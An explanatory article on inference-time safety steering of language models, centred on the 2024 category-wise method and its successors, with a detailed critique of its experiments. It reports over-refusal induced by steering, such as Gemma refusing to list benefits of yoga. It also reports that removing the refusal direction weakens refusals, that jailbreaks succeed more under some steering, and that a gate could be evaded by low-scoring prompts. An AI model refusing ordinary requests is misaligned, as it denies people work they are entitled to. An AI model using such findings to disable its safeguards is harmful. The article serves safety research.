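# Category-wise safety steering: a separate steering vector for each kind of harm

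## Steering vectors and the refusal direction before October 2024

Category-wise safety steering is a way to make a language model's replies safer without retraining the model. It adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal computations as the model writes, with a different vector for each category of harm, such as physical harm or hate speech. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues) proposed the method in October 2024 and appeared at the SafeGenAi workshop at NeurIPS 2024. Amrita Bhattacharjee, of Arizona State University, did the work as an intern at NVIDIA, where her three co-authors were employed.

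Most parts of category-wise steering predate it. Other researchers had already shown how to compute steering vectors and add them to a model, and in June 2024 one group found a vector that controls refusal.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then revise one after another. The models in the 2024 experiments have 32 layers each. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token. In GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, an activation can hold 1,600 numbers. We can picture it as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a vector as an arrow that moves the point.

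The running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. The usual reference for the term is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Its attention component draws on the activations of the earlier tokens and produces the attention output. A second component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately. If x is a token's residual stream on entering the layer, then:

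x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. Most steering methods read and change this stream, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues work on the attention output because harmful and harmless texts separated best there in their preliminary tests.

A base model is trained only to continue text, using a large amount of internet writing. It hasn't been trained to refuse, so it may continue from a harmful request as it would from any other text. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of replies provide the training signal. A chat model also receives each request inside a template, a set of fixed markers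 that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector to a model's activations can have a sensible effect only if directions in that space mean something. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions. The classic example comes from older networks that assign a vector to each word. In these networks, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single vector separates masculine words from their feminine counterparts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In a workshop paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, they concluded that if the hypothesis is true, one might control a model by pushing its activations along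 the direction of a concept.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models represent as points around a circle. The weak version has a good deal of support but is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always call a failed case an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that a feature is a direction to be tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also point out that many papers use the hypothesis to justify steering without testing it.

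The proofs of Park and colleagues cover only the final layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. Approximate linearity may be enough for practical purposes, which is roughly the position of the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025). But a general hypothesis is not enough to establish whether "harmful" is a direction in the middle layers of Llama 2, which has to be tested by adding the vector and reading the replies.

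### From a difference in means to a steering vector

The simplest way of finding a direction needs nothing beyond averages and subtraction. Take one set of texts that show some trait and another set that lack it, run the model on both, and record the activations at the same layer. The difference in means is the average over the first set minus the average over the second:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

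Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the average activations for the two sets of texts were (5, 2) and (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both averages, leaving only the first. Any other difference between the sets, such as topic, length or style, also remains in the vector, even if the researcher didn't want it there, so the choice of texts determines what the vector captures.

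To steer, a program adds the vector to an activation h during generation:

h′ = h + m × v

The multiplier m sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts is enough to make a steering vector. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second residual stream from the first at one layer. It then scales the result and adds it back while the model processes a user's prompt. With the love/hate vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with an endearment instead of an insult. The method can also steer the topic of a completion. A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, added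 at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

The gains on toxicity, the test closest to safety, were much smaller, and this early work already showed a trade-off between safety and text quality. On 1,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic continuations, activation addition lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Llama 3's toxicity score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with hardly any loss of fluency.

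A steering vector computed from one pair of prompts also captures incidental differences between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under the first author's former surname, Rimsky) objected that activation addition worked for some behaviours and not others, and depended too much on the prompt. Their alternative, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and the same two options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The method takes the difference between the two prompts' residual stream activations at that letter, averages it over all the pairs, and adds the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

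Panickssery and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, for seven behaviours including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. Steering worked best around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Vectors computed on the Llama 2 base model also worked on the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, which suggests that chat training did not change the middle layers much.

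For refusal, though, steering changed multiple-choice answers but had almost no effect on free text. On multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with a multiplier of +1 and 0.56 with −1. GPT-4 scored free text from the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 10 for refusal, and the corresponding scores were 4.62, 4.62 and 4.60. A safety method has to change what a model writes, and a vector that changes which option the model picks may not do that.

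### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, got a much stronger effect by comparing the requests themselves. They took harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 of each to compute directions and 32 of each to choose among them. The study covered 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3).

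They read the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. At these positions the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply, so they are a natural place to look for what determines whether it answers or refuses. At every layer and position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gave many candidate vectors for each model.

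To choose among the candidate vectors, they measured how each one affected refusal on the held-out instructions. Generating full replies for each one would have taken too long, so they measured the probability that the reply would open with a token typical of that model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The chosen vector had to make the model refuse harmless instructions when added. It also had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers, because a vector from the last layers might only encode those opening words.

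The layer and token position of the selected refusal direction varied from model to model. In Llama 2 7B, the direction came from layer 14 of 32 and the last template token. In Llama 3 8B, it came from layer 12 of 32 and the fifth token from the end. Among the largest models, it came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Because no single depth suits every model, a layer that works for one is at best a guess for another.

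Arditi and colleagues then added the chosen vector at its own layer and at all token positions, without a separate multiplier. The vector's length is the distance between the two averages, so adding it once moves the activations for a typical harmless instruction to about where those for harmful instructions lie. Adding the vector made the models refuse 100 further Alpaca instructions that they seldom refused when unmodified. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Refusing a harmless request in this way is called over-refusal. Removing the direction instead weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests.

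The direction's effect on refusal is better established than what it represents. The harmful instructions differ from the harmless ones in content, but the model also refuses nearly all of them, so a difference in means cannot separate harmful content from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that "refusal direction" is a label for the vector's function, and that the vector might equally represent "harm" or "danger". They describe the paper as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to extract such a direction. Their procedure also averaged many kinds of harmful instructions together, from fraud to violence, and selected one vector per model, so it could not show whether different harms have their own directions. Later studies have found more than one direction.

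### Two reasons for steering by category

Bhattacharjee and colleagues start from the drawbacks of safety training, which takes large datasets and a great deal of computing power. Attackers can still draw harmful replies from a trained model, and further training on an unrelated task can erode its protection. They argue that an operator cannot feasibly repeat this training when it has to change its moderation policy at short notice. Swapping a stored vector while the model is running would take far fewer resources.

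That argument holds against full retraining, but other methods also need little compute. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two GPUs, and computed a CAA vector in under five minutes on one. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, takes even less compute. In their multiple-choice tests on the 13-billion-parameter model, a system prompt in favour of refusal raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.95, while the steering vector alone raised it to 0.86. Even if steering does need less compute than the alternatives, that is as much a reason to use a single refusal direction as to use a set of vectors for different harms.

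Category vectors are meant to allow finer control than a general safety setting. Turning up a general setting to suppress one kind of harmful content also makes the model more cautious about other kinds. The 2024 paper says little more about this than that category vectors allow "fine-grained control". *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of the 2024 paper's four authors, gives the example of a character in a crime-based video game who has to be able to talk about crime. General moderation would block much of the dialogue and spoil the game, so the developer needs to restrict some categories and leave others open. Even within a restricted category, a character who breaks off to apologise is no longer in character, so both papers aim for a harmless reply instead of a refusal.

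## How the 2024 method computes and applies a vector for each category

Category-wise steering has two stages. In advance, Bhattacharjee and colleagues run texts through the model, compute a vector for each category of harm at each layer, and store the results. While the model replies to a user, a program adds one of the stored vectors to the model's activations. Both stages require access to the model's internals, so an outsider cannot apply the method to a model available only through a website. The researchers assume that the model learned enough about safety in training, and that steering only has to guide it towards safe replies it could have written without steering.

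### The unsupervised vector

To compute a vector for a category c, the method needs a set of unsafe texts from that category and a set of safe texts. The model reads every text, and a program records the attention outputs at all 32 layers. Equation 1 in the paper is a difference in means, which the program works out separately for each layer:

v(c) = average attention output on the safe texts − average attention output on the unsafe texts of category c

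Every token has its own attention output, so the method must first reduce each text to a single activation per layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not say how they did this for Equation 1, but Ghosh and colleagues, who reuse the equation in *SafeSteer*, average over all the tokens. In Llama 2 7B, an activation holds 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers, so each category takes up about 131,000 numbers. The model itself has 7 billion weights, so an operator could easily store vectors for dozens of categories.

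Because Equation 1 subtracts unsafe from safe, adding v(c) moves the activations away from those that harmful texts produce. The refusal direction points the other way, from harmless to harmful requests, because it relies on a chat model's tendency to refuse. A category vector is meant to work even in a base model that was never trained to refuse.

The authors call this vector "unsupervised", meaning only that nobody checks how the model responds to the texts. Someone must still have sorted the texts into safe and unsafe beforehand.

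### The guided vector

A chat model refuses many harmful prompts, and a base model may give a harmless reply. The unsafe average used for the unsupervised vector includes all harmful prompts, even those the model would have handled well. To remove this noise, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compute a "guided" vector, which depends on what the model writes.

Algorithm 1 in the paper collects the activations. The model replies to every prompt in the safe and unsafe sets, and the algorithm averages each layer's attention outputs over the tokens of the reply. GPT-4 then reads each prompt with its reply and labels the reply "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Algorithm 2 puts the activation in a safe list or an unsafe list according to that label, whichever set the prompt came from. It has no step for "unsure", so it leaves those replies out. The guided vector is the average of the safe list minus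 the average of the unsafe list.

Suppose a category has 50 harmful prompts and the model refuses 15 of them. For the unsupervised vector, the unsafe average includes the activations from all 50. For the guided vector, GPT-4 should label the 15 refusals safe, so their activations join the safe list and the unsafe average includes only those from the 35 prompts where the model wrote something harmful.

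Guidance takes more compute, because the model has to reply to every prompt and a second model has to judge each reply. It also works only if the model produces enough unsafe replies. If a chat model refused nearly every prompt, the unsafe list would contain only a handful of replies, and their average would be unreliable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the method's overall goal as moving activations into safe "non-refusal regions", but when they introduce the guided vector, they describe refusal as a behaviour to encourage. These aims are in some tension. If many of the replies in the safe list are refusals, the vector will probably point partly towards refusing.

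### Pruning the pairs

For the unsupervised vector, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also try a filter. They match each harmful text with a harmless one and subtract the harmful text's activation from the harmless one's. Averaging these differences over all pairs would give the vector from Equation 1. Instead, they compute the norm of each difference (its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and keep only the pairs whose norm is above the median.

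Suppose an attention output had only two numbers, and four pairs of texts gave these differences:

| Pair | Safe minus unsafe | Norm | Kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | no |
| 3 | (1.8, 0.4) | 1.84 | yes |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | no |

The median norm is 1.08, halfway between 0.32 and 1.84. The mean of all four differences is (1.025, 0.2), while the mean of just the first and third is (1.9, 0.2).

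The reason for the filter is that the two texts in a pair often share a topic. If their activations are nearly the same, the model may not be separating the harm from the topic, and the pair then carries little information about harm. This is plausible, but the norm of the difference can also be large because one text is longer or has an unusual style, and the filter keeps those pairs too. The reasoning is weaker still when the safe texts are unrelated to the harmful ones, since the size of the difference then depends partly on how the texts happen to be paired.

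### Adding the vector to the attention output

To steer, the program picks a layer and adds that layer's vector for the chosen category, scaled by the multiplier m. This is Equation 2:

new attention output = attention output + m × v(c)

Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that they add the vector to the "self-attention weights", which cannot be literally right. Attention weights can mean the numbers fixed in training, but these form large matrices, each with millions of entries in Llama 2 7B. The term can also mean the proportions in which a token draws on the tokens before it, but the number of those changes with the length of the text. The attention output is the natural place to add the vector, because the vector is an average of attention outputs and has 4,096 numbers, as each output does.

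The layer then adds its attention output to the residual stream, and the vector goes with it:

x′ = x + attention output + m × v(c)

The immediate effect is therefore the same as adding the vector to the residual stream between the layer's attention component and its MLP. The 2024 method differs from residual-stream steering much more in where it gets the vector than in where it adds it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues add the vector at every token position, in both the user's prompt and the reply, whereas CAA doesn't add it to the prompt. They always apply a vector at the layer it came from, because it might mean something else in another layer. They try layers 14, 20, 25 and 31, counting from 0, so layer 31 is the last. A vector added there can influence only that layer's MLP and the choice of the next token. Layer 31 is also in the last fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues ruled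 out as a source of refusal directions.

With an unpruned vector, a multiplier of 1 moves an activation from the unsafe average to the safe one, and 0.5 moves it halfway. The sample replies in the 2024 paper were produced by steering at layer 14 with a multiplier of 1.0. Ghosh and colleagues later used 0.5 in their comparison with other methods.

In the toy example, the pruned vector is (1.9, 0.2), the multiplier is 0.5 and the attention output is (−1, 0.6). Adding half the vector, (0.95, 0.1), gives a new attention output of (−0.05, 0.7). The unpruned vector would have changed the first number much less, giving (−0.49, 0.7).

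Pruning can also lengthen a vector, an effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not discuss. It turned the toy vector by only about five degrees but made it about 1.8 times as long, so at a fixed multiplier the vector steers about 1.8 times as strongly. Real vectors will tend to lengthen too, as long as the large differences point in roughly similar directions. If a pruned vector makes replies safer, the reason may be a cleaner direction or stronger steering. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to scale the pruned and unpruned vectors to the same length before comparing them.

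### Matched or generic safe texts

Equation 1 does not specify which safe texts to use, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues test two options. One is to use matched texts, which they made by having GPT-4 rewrite each harmful question with as few changes as possible, so that it kept its content but became harmless. For example, a question about committing fraud in medical billing became one about preventing it. Because the topic is nearly the same in both texts, the subtraction mostly cancels it, which should leave the difference between harmful and harmless intent.

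The rewriting can introduce a new theme, though. The paper gives one sample rewrite for each of eleven categories, and four of these rewrites contain the word "prevent". A vector computed from such pairs may push the model towards advice on prevention as well as towards harmlessness in general.

Generic safe texts are harmless instructions unrelated to the category. They are easier to obtain because nobody has to write a counterpart to each harmful question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also reason that an operator may sometimes prefer a generic safe reply, such as a refusal, to one that stays on the topic and dodges the request. But with generic texts the topic does not cancel out, so a vector for crime points away from crime as a subject as well as from harmful requests about it, which would be a drawback in a crime-based video game.

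The choice also affects how far the vectors for different categories can differ. If categories A and B share one generic safe set, its average drops out when we subtract one vector from the other:

v(A) − v(B) = average on unsafe texts of B − average on unsafe texts of A

All of the difference comes from the unsafe texts, and much of it may be due to topic. With matched texts the topics mostly cancel, and the vectors for A and B could be so similar that one might work for both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report how similar their category vectors are, so their paper does not show how much of each vector is specific to its category.

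### Choosing a vector at run time

Equation 2 can be used only after someone has chosen a category. In the experiments, each test prompt came from a dataset that gave its category, so the experimenters knew which vector to use. A deployed system receives prompts without labels, and the 2024 paper has no procedure for deciding which category's vector to apply to a prompt, or whether to apply one.

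An operator could leave one vector on all the time, but it would then shift harmless prompts as much as harmful ones. Putting a classifier in front of the model would avoid this, but it would add a second system whose mistakes would become steering mistakes. The best reason to steer the prompts it flags instead of blocking them is the one the authors give for steering in general, that a harmless reply is sometimes more useful than none. Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem of prompts that belong to several categories.

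A month before the 2024 paper, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) published a partial solution in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They compute a "condition vector" from prompts of a given kind and measure how closely the model's activation lines up with it. If the result crosses a threshold, the program adds a refusal vector for the rest of the reply. An operator can join several conditions with "or", so that the model refuses hate speech or adult content and answers everything else. They use categories to decide when to steer, but always steer towards refusal.

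*FineSteer*, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, splits the problem into deciding when to steer and building the vector. It does not cite the 2024 paper, but its design includes much of what the 2024 method lacks.

Their first stage is a gate. From the activations of training prompts that need intervention, they find a small set of directions, a subspace, that captures most of the variation among those prompts. For a new prompt, they subtract the training average from its activation and compute the share of the squared length that lies inside the subspace:

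s = (length of the part inside the subspace)² ÷ (length of the whole)²

If the subspace were the first axis of a two-dimensional space, (3, 1) would score 9/10 and (1, 3) would score 1/10. A high score means the prompt resembles those that need steering, and a low score results in little or no steering.

The second stage builds a vector for the individual prompt. For every training prompt, Weng and colleagues take the activation with a preferred reply minus the activation with an undesired one, and a clustering algorithm groups these differences by direction. The centre of each group serves as a prototype vector. A small trained network mixes the prototypes in proportions that depend on the prompt and then adds a fine correction. The full intervention is:

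h′ = h + m × g × v(q)

Here g is the output of the gate, between 0 and 1, and v(q) is the vector for the prompt q.

Weng and colleagues tested FineSteer on 700 jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. FineSteer raised the share of jailbreaks rejected from 49 to 98 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 21 to 99 percent for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. BiPO, a method that learns one vector and applies it to every prompt, did about as well. But in a test of over-refusal, Llama complied with only 8 percent of the harmless prompts under BiPO, compared with 91 percent under FineSteer and 93 percent without steering.

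The gate provides most of the protection for ordinary use. Without it, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97 to 34 percent, compared with 95 percent under the full system. Replacing the tailored vectors with one fixed vector had a smaller effect, lowering the rejection rate on one hard family of jailbreaks from 97 to 88 percent. Weng and colleagues tested only models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. They warn that an attacker might get past the gate by writing a harmful prompt that receives a low score.

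FineSteer still doesn't give an operator full control by category. Its prototypes come from clustering and may not match the categories in a moderation policy, such as fraud or self-harm, so there is no obvious way to switch one category off. Its safety test also counted rejections as successes, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues want a harmless reply that keeps the conversation going.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the 2024 work and keeps the named categories. Its method, CAM-Steer, stores the average safe and unsafe activations for each of seven categories. It then takes the activation at the last token of a new prompt and computes a risk score for each category, based on how much closer the activation's direction is to the unsafe average than to the safe one. These scores set the weights for combining the seven category vectors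 and how far to turn the activation towards the combined vector. If all the scores are zero, the activation is unchanged.

SafeSteer has no way of choosing a category, so Wang and colleagues had to give it the true category of every prompt when they compared it with CAM-Steer. Even then, SafeSteer made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct respond safely to 82 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 93 percent for CAM-Steer and 72 percent without steering.

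They also changed parts of CAM-Steer to see which ones mattered. With a single risk score and a single vector for all harms, the success rate fell by 5.8 percentage points on Qwen3 8B, 4.8 on Llama and 1.3 on Gemma 2 9B. When they kept the separate risk scores to decide when and how strongly to steer, but weighted all seven vectors equally, it fell by 1.9, 2.6 and 1.3 points respectively. On Qwen and Llama, much of the benefit of having categories seems to come from recognising that a prompt is harmful, and the rest from picking the vector that matches the harm.

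## What the 2024 experiments measured and found

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their category vectors on two models, which they call Llama 2 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B. Steering lowered the share of unsafe replies in every combination of model and category they report, often to zero with Llama 3. It is less clear whether the steered replies were useful. The experiments also do not show that a separate vector for each harm works better than one vector for all of them.

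### Models, prompts and judges

Both models were probably base models. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of SafeSteer, uses the same pair and links to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, although its list of limitations calls one of them instruction-tuned. If both were base models, that would help explain why they gave unsafe replies to between 57 and 93 percent of the harmful prompts without steering. A chat model would have refused many of those prompts.

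The harmful prompts came from two public collections, CatQA and BeaverTails. CatQA has 550 questions, 50 in each of 11 categories. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three of these categories: adult content, physical harm, and one that covers hate, harassment and violence. BeaverTails has about 330,000 prompts with replies, labelled as safe or with one or more of 14 categories of harm. They used three of these categories: child abuse, terrorism and organised crime, and hate speech and offensive language. They computed each BeaverTails vector from 1,500 harmful samples and tested it on another 150 to 200.

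CatQA contains no harmless questions, so its matched safe texts were GPT-4's rewrites of the harmful questions, and its generic safe texts were everyday instructions from Alpaca. BeaverTails has its own safe category, which served as a generic set, so there are no BeaverTails results with matched texts.

GPT-4 also judged the replies, using the same three labels it had used to sort replies for the guided vectors. The unsafe response rate is the percentage of replies it labelled unsafe. Any bias in GPT-4's labelling could therefore influence a guided vector and then make that vector's results look better.

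The 2024 experiments measured text quality with Nemotron-340B, an NVIDIA reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate a reply). It scores helpfulness and coherence, typically from 0 to 4. The unsteered models scored only 0.3 to 1.3 for helpfulness, while Ghosh and colleagues later found that unsteered Llama 2 chat scored 3.1 to 3.3 on the same three BeaverTails categories.

### Results for matched, generic and guided vectors

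The table gives results for one category from each collection. Each cell shows the score without steering, followed by the score with it.

| Prompts | Model | Vector | Unsafe replies (%) | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA: hate, harassment, violence | Llama 2 | matched | 80 → 65 | 0.660 → 0.280 | 2.212 → 2.116 |
| | Llama 2 | generic | 80 → 0 | 0.660 → 0.726 | 2.290 → 1.969 |
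| | Llama 2 | guided | 80 → 50 | 0.660 → 0.485 | 2.212 → 2.059 |
| | Llama 3 | matched | 92.5 → 0 | 0.955 → 0.519 | 2.966 → 1.866 |
| | Llama 3 | generic | 92.5 → 0 | 1.012 → 1.220 | 2.947 → 2.730 |
| | Llama 3 | guided | 92.5 → 0 | 0.955 → 0.340 | 2.966 → 1.713 |
| BeaverTails: terrorism, organised crime | Llama 2 | generic | 82.66 → 48 | 0.348 → 0.231 | 2.286 → 2.062 |
| | Llama 2 | guided | 82.66 → 64 | 0.324 → 0.222 | 2.294 → 2.037 |
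| | Llama 3 | generic | 85.33 → 3.33 | 0.511 → 0.596 | 2.531 → 1.988 |
| | Llama 3 | guided | 85.33 → 7.33 | 0.484 → 1.793 | 2.489 → 2.658 |

With matched safe texts, Llama 3's unsafe rate fell to zero in all three CatQA categories, while Llama 2's fell by only 10 to 25 percentage points. Llama 3 also lost more coherence, about one point in each category, compared with 0.1 or less for Llama 2. The vectors may have steered Llama 3 more strongly, but it is impossible to tell because Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report how long the vectors are relative to each model's activations.

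Generic safe texts did better on CatQA, where they brought Llama 2's unsafe rate to zero in two of the three categories, and helpfulness rose in four of the six combinations of model and category. The researchers conclude that an operator may not need to write matched pairs. On BeaverTails, the generic vectors left Llama 3 with unsafe rates of 0.67 to 3.33 percent and Llama 2 with 32 to 58 percent, and coherence fell in every case.

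Guidance had mixed effects. On CatQA, it lowered Llama 2's unsafe rate further than the unguided vectors with matched texts did, but helpfulness and coherence fell in every category for both models. On BeaverTails, it was slightly worse for safety than the unguided vectors, but Llama 3's replies became more helpful in all three categories and coherence barely fell in any. The paper's text gives Llama 3's unsafe rate here as 0, but the table shows 3.33 to 7.33 percent.

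These guided BeaverTails results are still the best evidence that steering can make replies safer and keep them helpful. The paper's largest gain in helpfulness was on terrorism and organised crime, where the score rose from 0.484 to 1.793. Unsteered Llama 2 chat scores 3.3 in that category, so the steered replies were well below the helpfulness that ordinary chat training achieves.

Pruning, which drops the pairs of texts whose activations differ least, appears only in a chart of CatQA results. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it lowered the unsafe rate in all three categories for both models, often with no loss of quality. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where Llama 3's unsafe rate reaches zero in all three categories without pruning, so pruning could not lower it further. The chart presumably uses settings other than the best ones, and some of the improvement may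 come from pruned vectors being longer.

### Meaningless replies

A model that writes gibberish will rarely write anything unsafe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this and expect the quality scores to detect gibberish, but their examples suggest that the scores can miss it.

The paper includes eight steered replies to randomly chosen CatQA questions, all from Llama 2. The four produced with matched vectors are readable, though sometimes confused. One, for example, defines hate speech as speech that does not discriminate against anyone. Three of the four produced with generic vectors are strings of "the", "and", "of" and stray numerals. All three come from the two categories in which the generic vector cut the unsafe rate from 80 percent to zero. The readable one comes from adult content, where the rate fell only from 70 to 60 percent.

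Four replies are too few to estimate how common the problem was, but it is very unlikely to have been rare at these settings. If only a tenth of the replies had been meaningless, a random four would include three or more such replies less than 0.5% of the time.

GPT-4 had no label for a meaningless reply. It could choose "safe" or "unsure", and either would lower the unsafe rate. The reward model's scores barely reflected the problem either. In the two affected categories, helpfulness rose from 0.660 to 0.726 and from 0.781 to 0.929, while coherence fell by less than 0.4, to just under 2. Helpfulness could not have fallen much, because the unsteered replies already scored close to the bottom of the scale.

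The replies that GPT-4 scored may have been better than the printed ones, which would make the zeros more credible. The printed replies use a multiplier of 1.0, and the tables do not give the multiplier behind each result. But the doubt about the zeros also applies to Llama 3, for which the paper prints no replies. With matched vectors, Llama 3's coherence fell to between 1.44 and 1.95, about as low as in the two Llama 2 categories with meaningless text, or lower. Its results with generic Alpaca texts are more believable, because coherence stayed above 2.5.

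Later work shows more plainly that a safety score alone can make a model look improved when its other abilities have declined. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, presented in March 2026, Goyal and Daumé tested steering methods meant to reduce over-refusal. One method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's safety score on harmful prompts from 0.88 to 0.93, but lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33 and its fluency score from about −4 to −16.

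A simple way to distinguish safe replies from unintelligible ones is to give the judge a separate label for the latter. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, had their judge sort replies into safe, jailbroken and "non-comprehensible". A third label like this in the 2024 experiments would have shown how many of the replies that were no longer unsafe were still intelligible.

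### Small samples and best cases

The CatQA test was probably very small, judging by the reported percentages. In lowest terms, 92.5 percent is 37 out of 40, so the number of replies must be a multiple of 40. The category has only 50 questions, so if each was asked once, the test used exactly 40 and left ten for computing the vector. This is an inference, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not state the split. They may instead have asked fewer questions several times, or tested the vector on questions used to compute it, which would be a weaker test.

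If there were 40 replies, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and Llama 2's drop from 70 to 60 percent unsafe replies on adult content is a difference of four replies. Zero unsafe replies in 40 is compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 7 percent. The BeaverTails results are more reliable, with at least 150 test prompts per category and 1,500 harmful samples used to build each vector.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried four layers and an unstated set of multipliers, and their tables report the best drop found for each category and the layer that produced it. This was usually layer 14, but Llama 3's generic result for hate, harassment and violence comes from layer 25. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the layer and multiplier. If they chose these settings on the test prompts, an operator who had to fix them in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

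The unsteered scores also differ between tables, so small changes in helpfulness are weak evidence that steering had an effect. Before any steering, Llama 3's helpfulness on adult content is 0.544 in the table for matched vectors and 0.867 in the table for generic ones, although the unsafe rate is 87.5 percent in both. That gap, which could come from different random samples of replies, is larger than most of the changes that the researchers attribute to steering. The matched vector appears to raise helpfulness from 0.544 to 0.648, but 0.648 is a drop if the baseline is 0.867.

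### Untested alternatives to a category vector

None of the results so far shows that categories matter, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues always paired a vector with prompts from its own category. They could have checked whether the match made any difference by also steering the hate prompts with the physical-harm vector. If mismatched vectors worked equally well, an operator would have no reason to store one for each category.

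They also needed a pooled vector, computed from all the harms together. Their test of generic safe texts may look like a substitute, but it changes the wrong half of the subtraction:

generic category vector = average on generic safe texts − average on unsafe texts of one category

pooled vector = average on generic safe texts − average on unsafe texts of all categories

The generic vector for hate speech still uses hate speech as its unsafe texts, so comparing it with the matched vector shows which safe texts work better but not whether the unsafe texts have to come from a single category. In the later CAM-Steer experiments, which came closer to testing this, a single risk score and vector for all harms did only a few points worse than separate ones. Separate categories may help, but by far less than steering itself, which produced drops of 80 points or more on Llama 3 compared with no steering.

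A random vector of the same length would have been a useful third comparison. If it had also brought the unsafe rate close to zero, the likely reason would be that adding any large enough vector stops the model from writing coherent text.

The experiments also included no harmless prompts, so they cannot show whether a vector that is always on gives ordinary users worse answers or needless refusals. Such gaps were common at the time. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve works on steering and found that most tested fluency or general ability, but only two tested closely related behaviour, such as whether a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. None tested whether that behaviour held up under adversarial prompts.

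### Adversarial prompts and the safety cost of steering

CatQA's questions are openly harmful, and a method that works on them may still fail on jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé computed difference-in-means vectors to reduce over-refusal, and their examples of behavior to preserve included refusals of harmful requests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering lowered the safety score on plain harmful prompts only from 0.97 to 0.93, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.27 when jailbreak text preceded the same prompts.

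A vector with no obvious connection to safety can change how well a model resists attack. Li and colleagues computed CAA vectors for various behaviours, such as hallucination and openness, and added them to six chat models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tried 100 harmful requests, alone and with two simple attack templates. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

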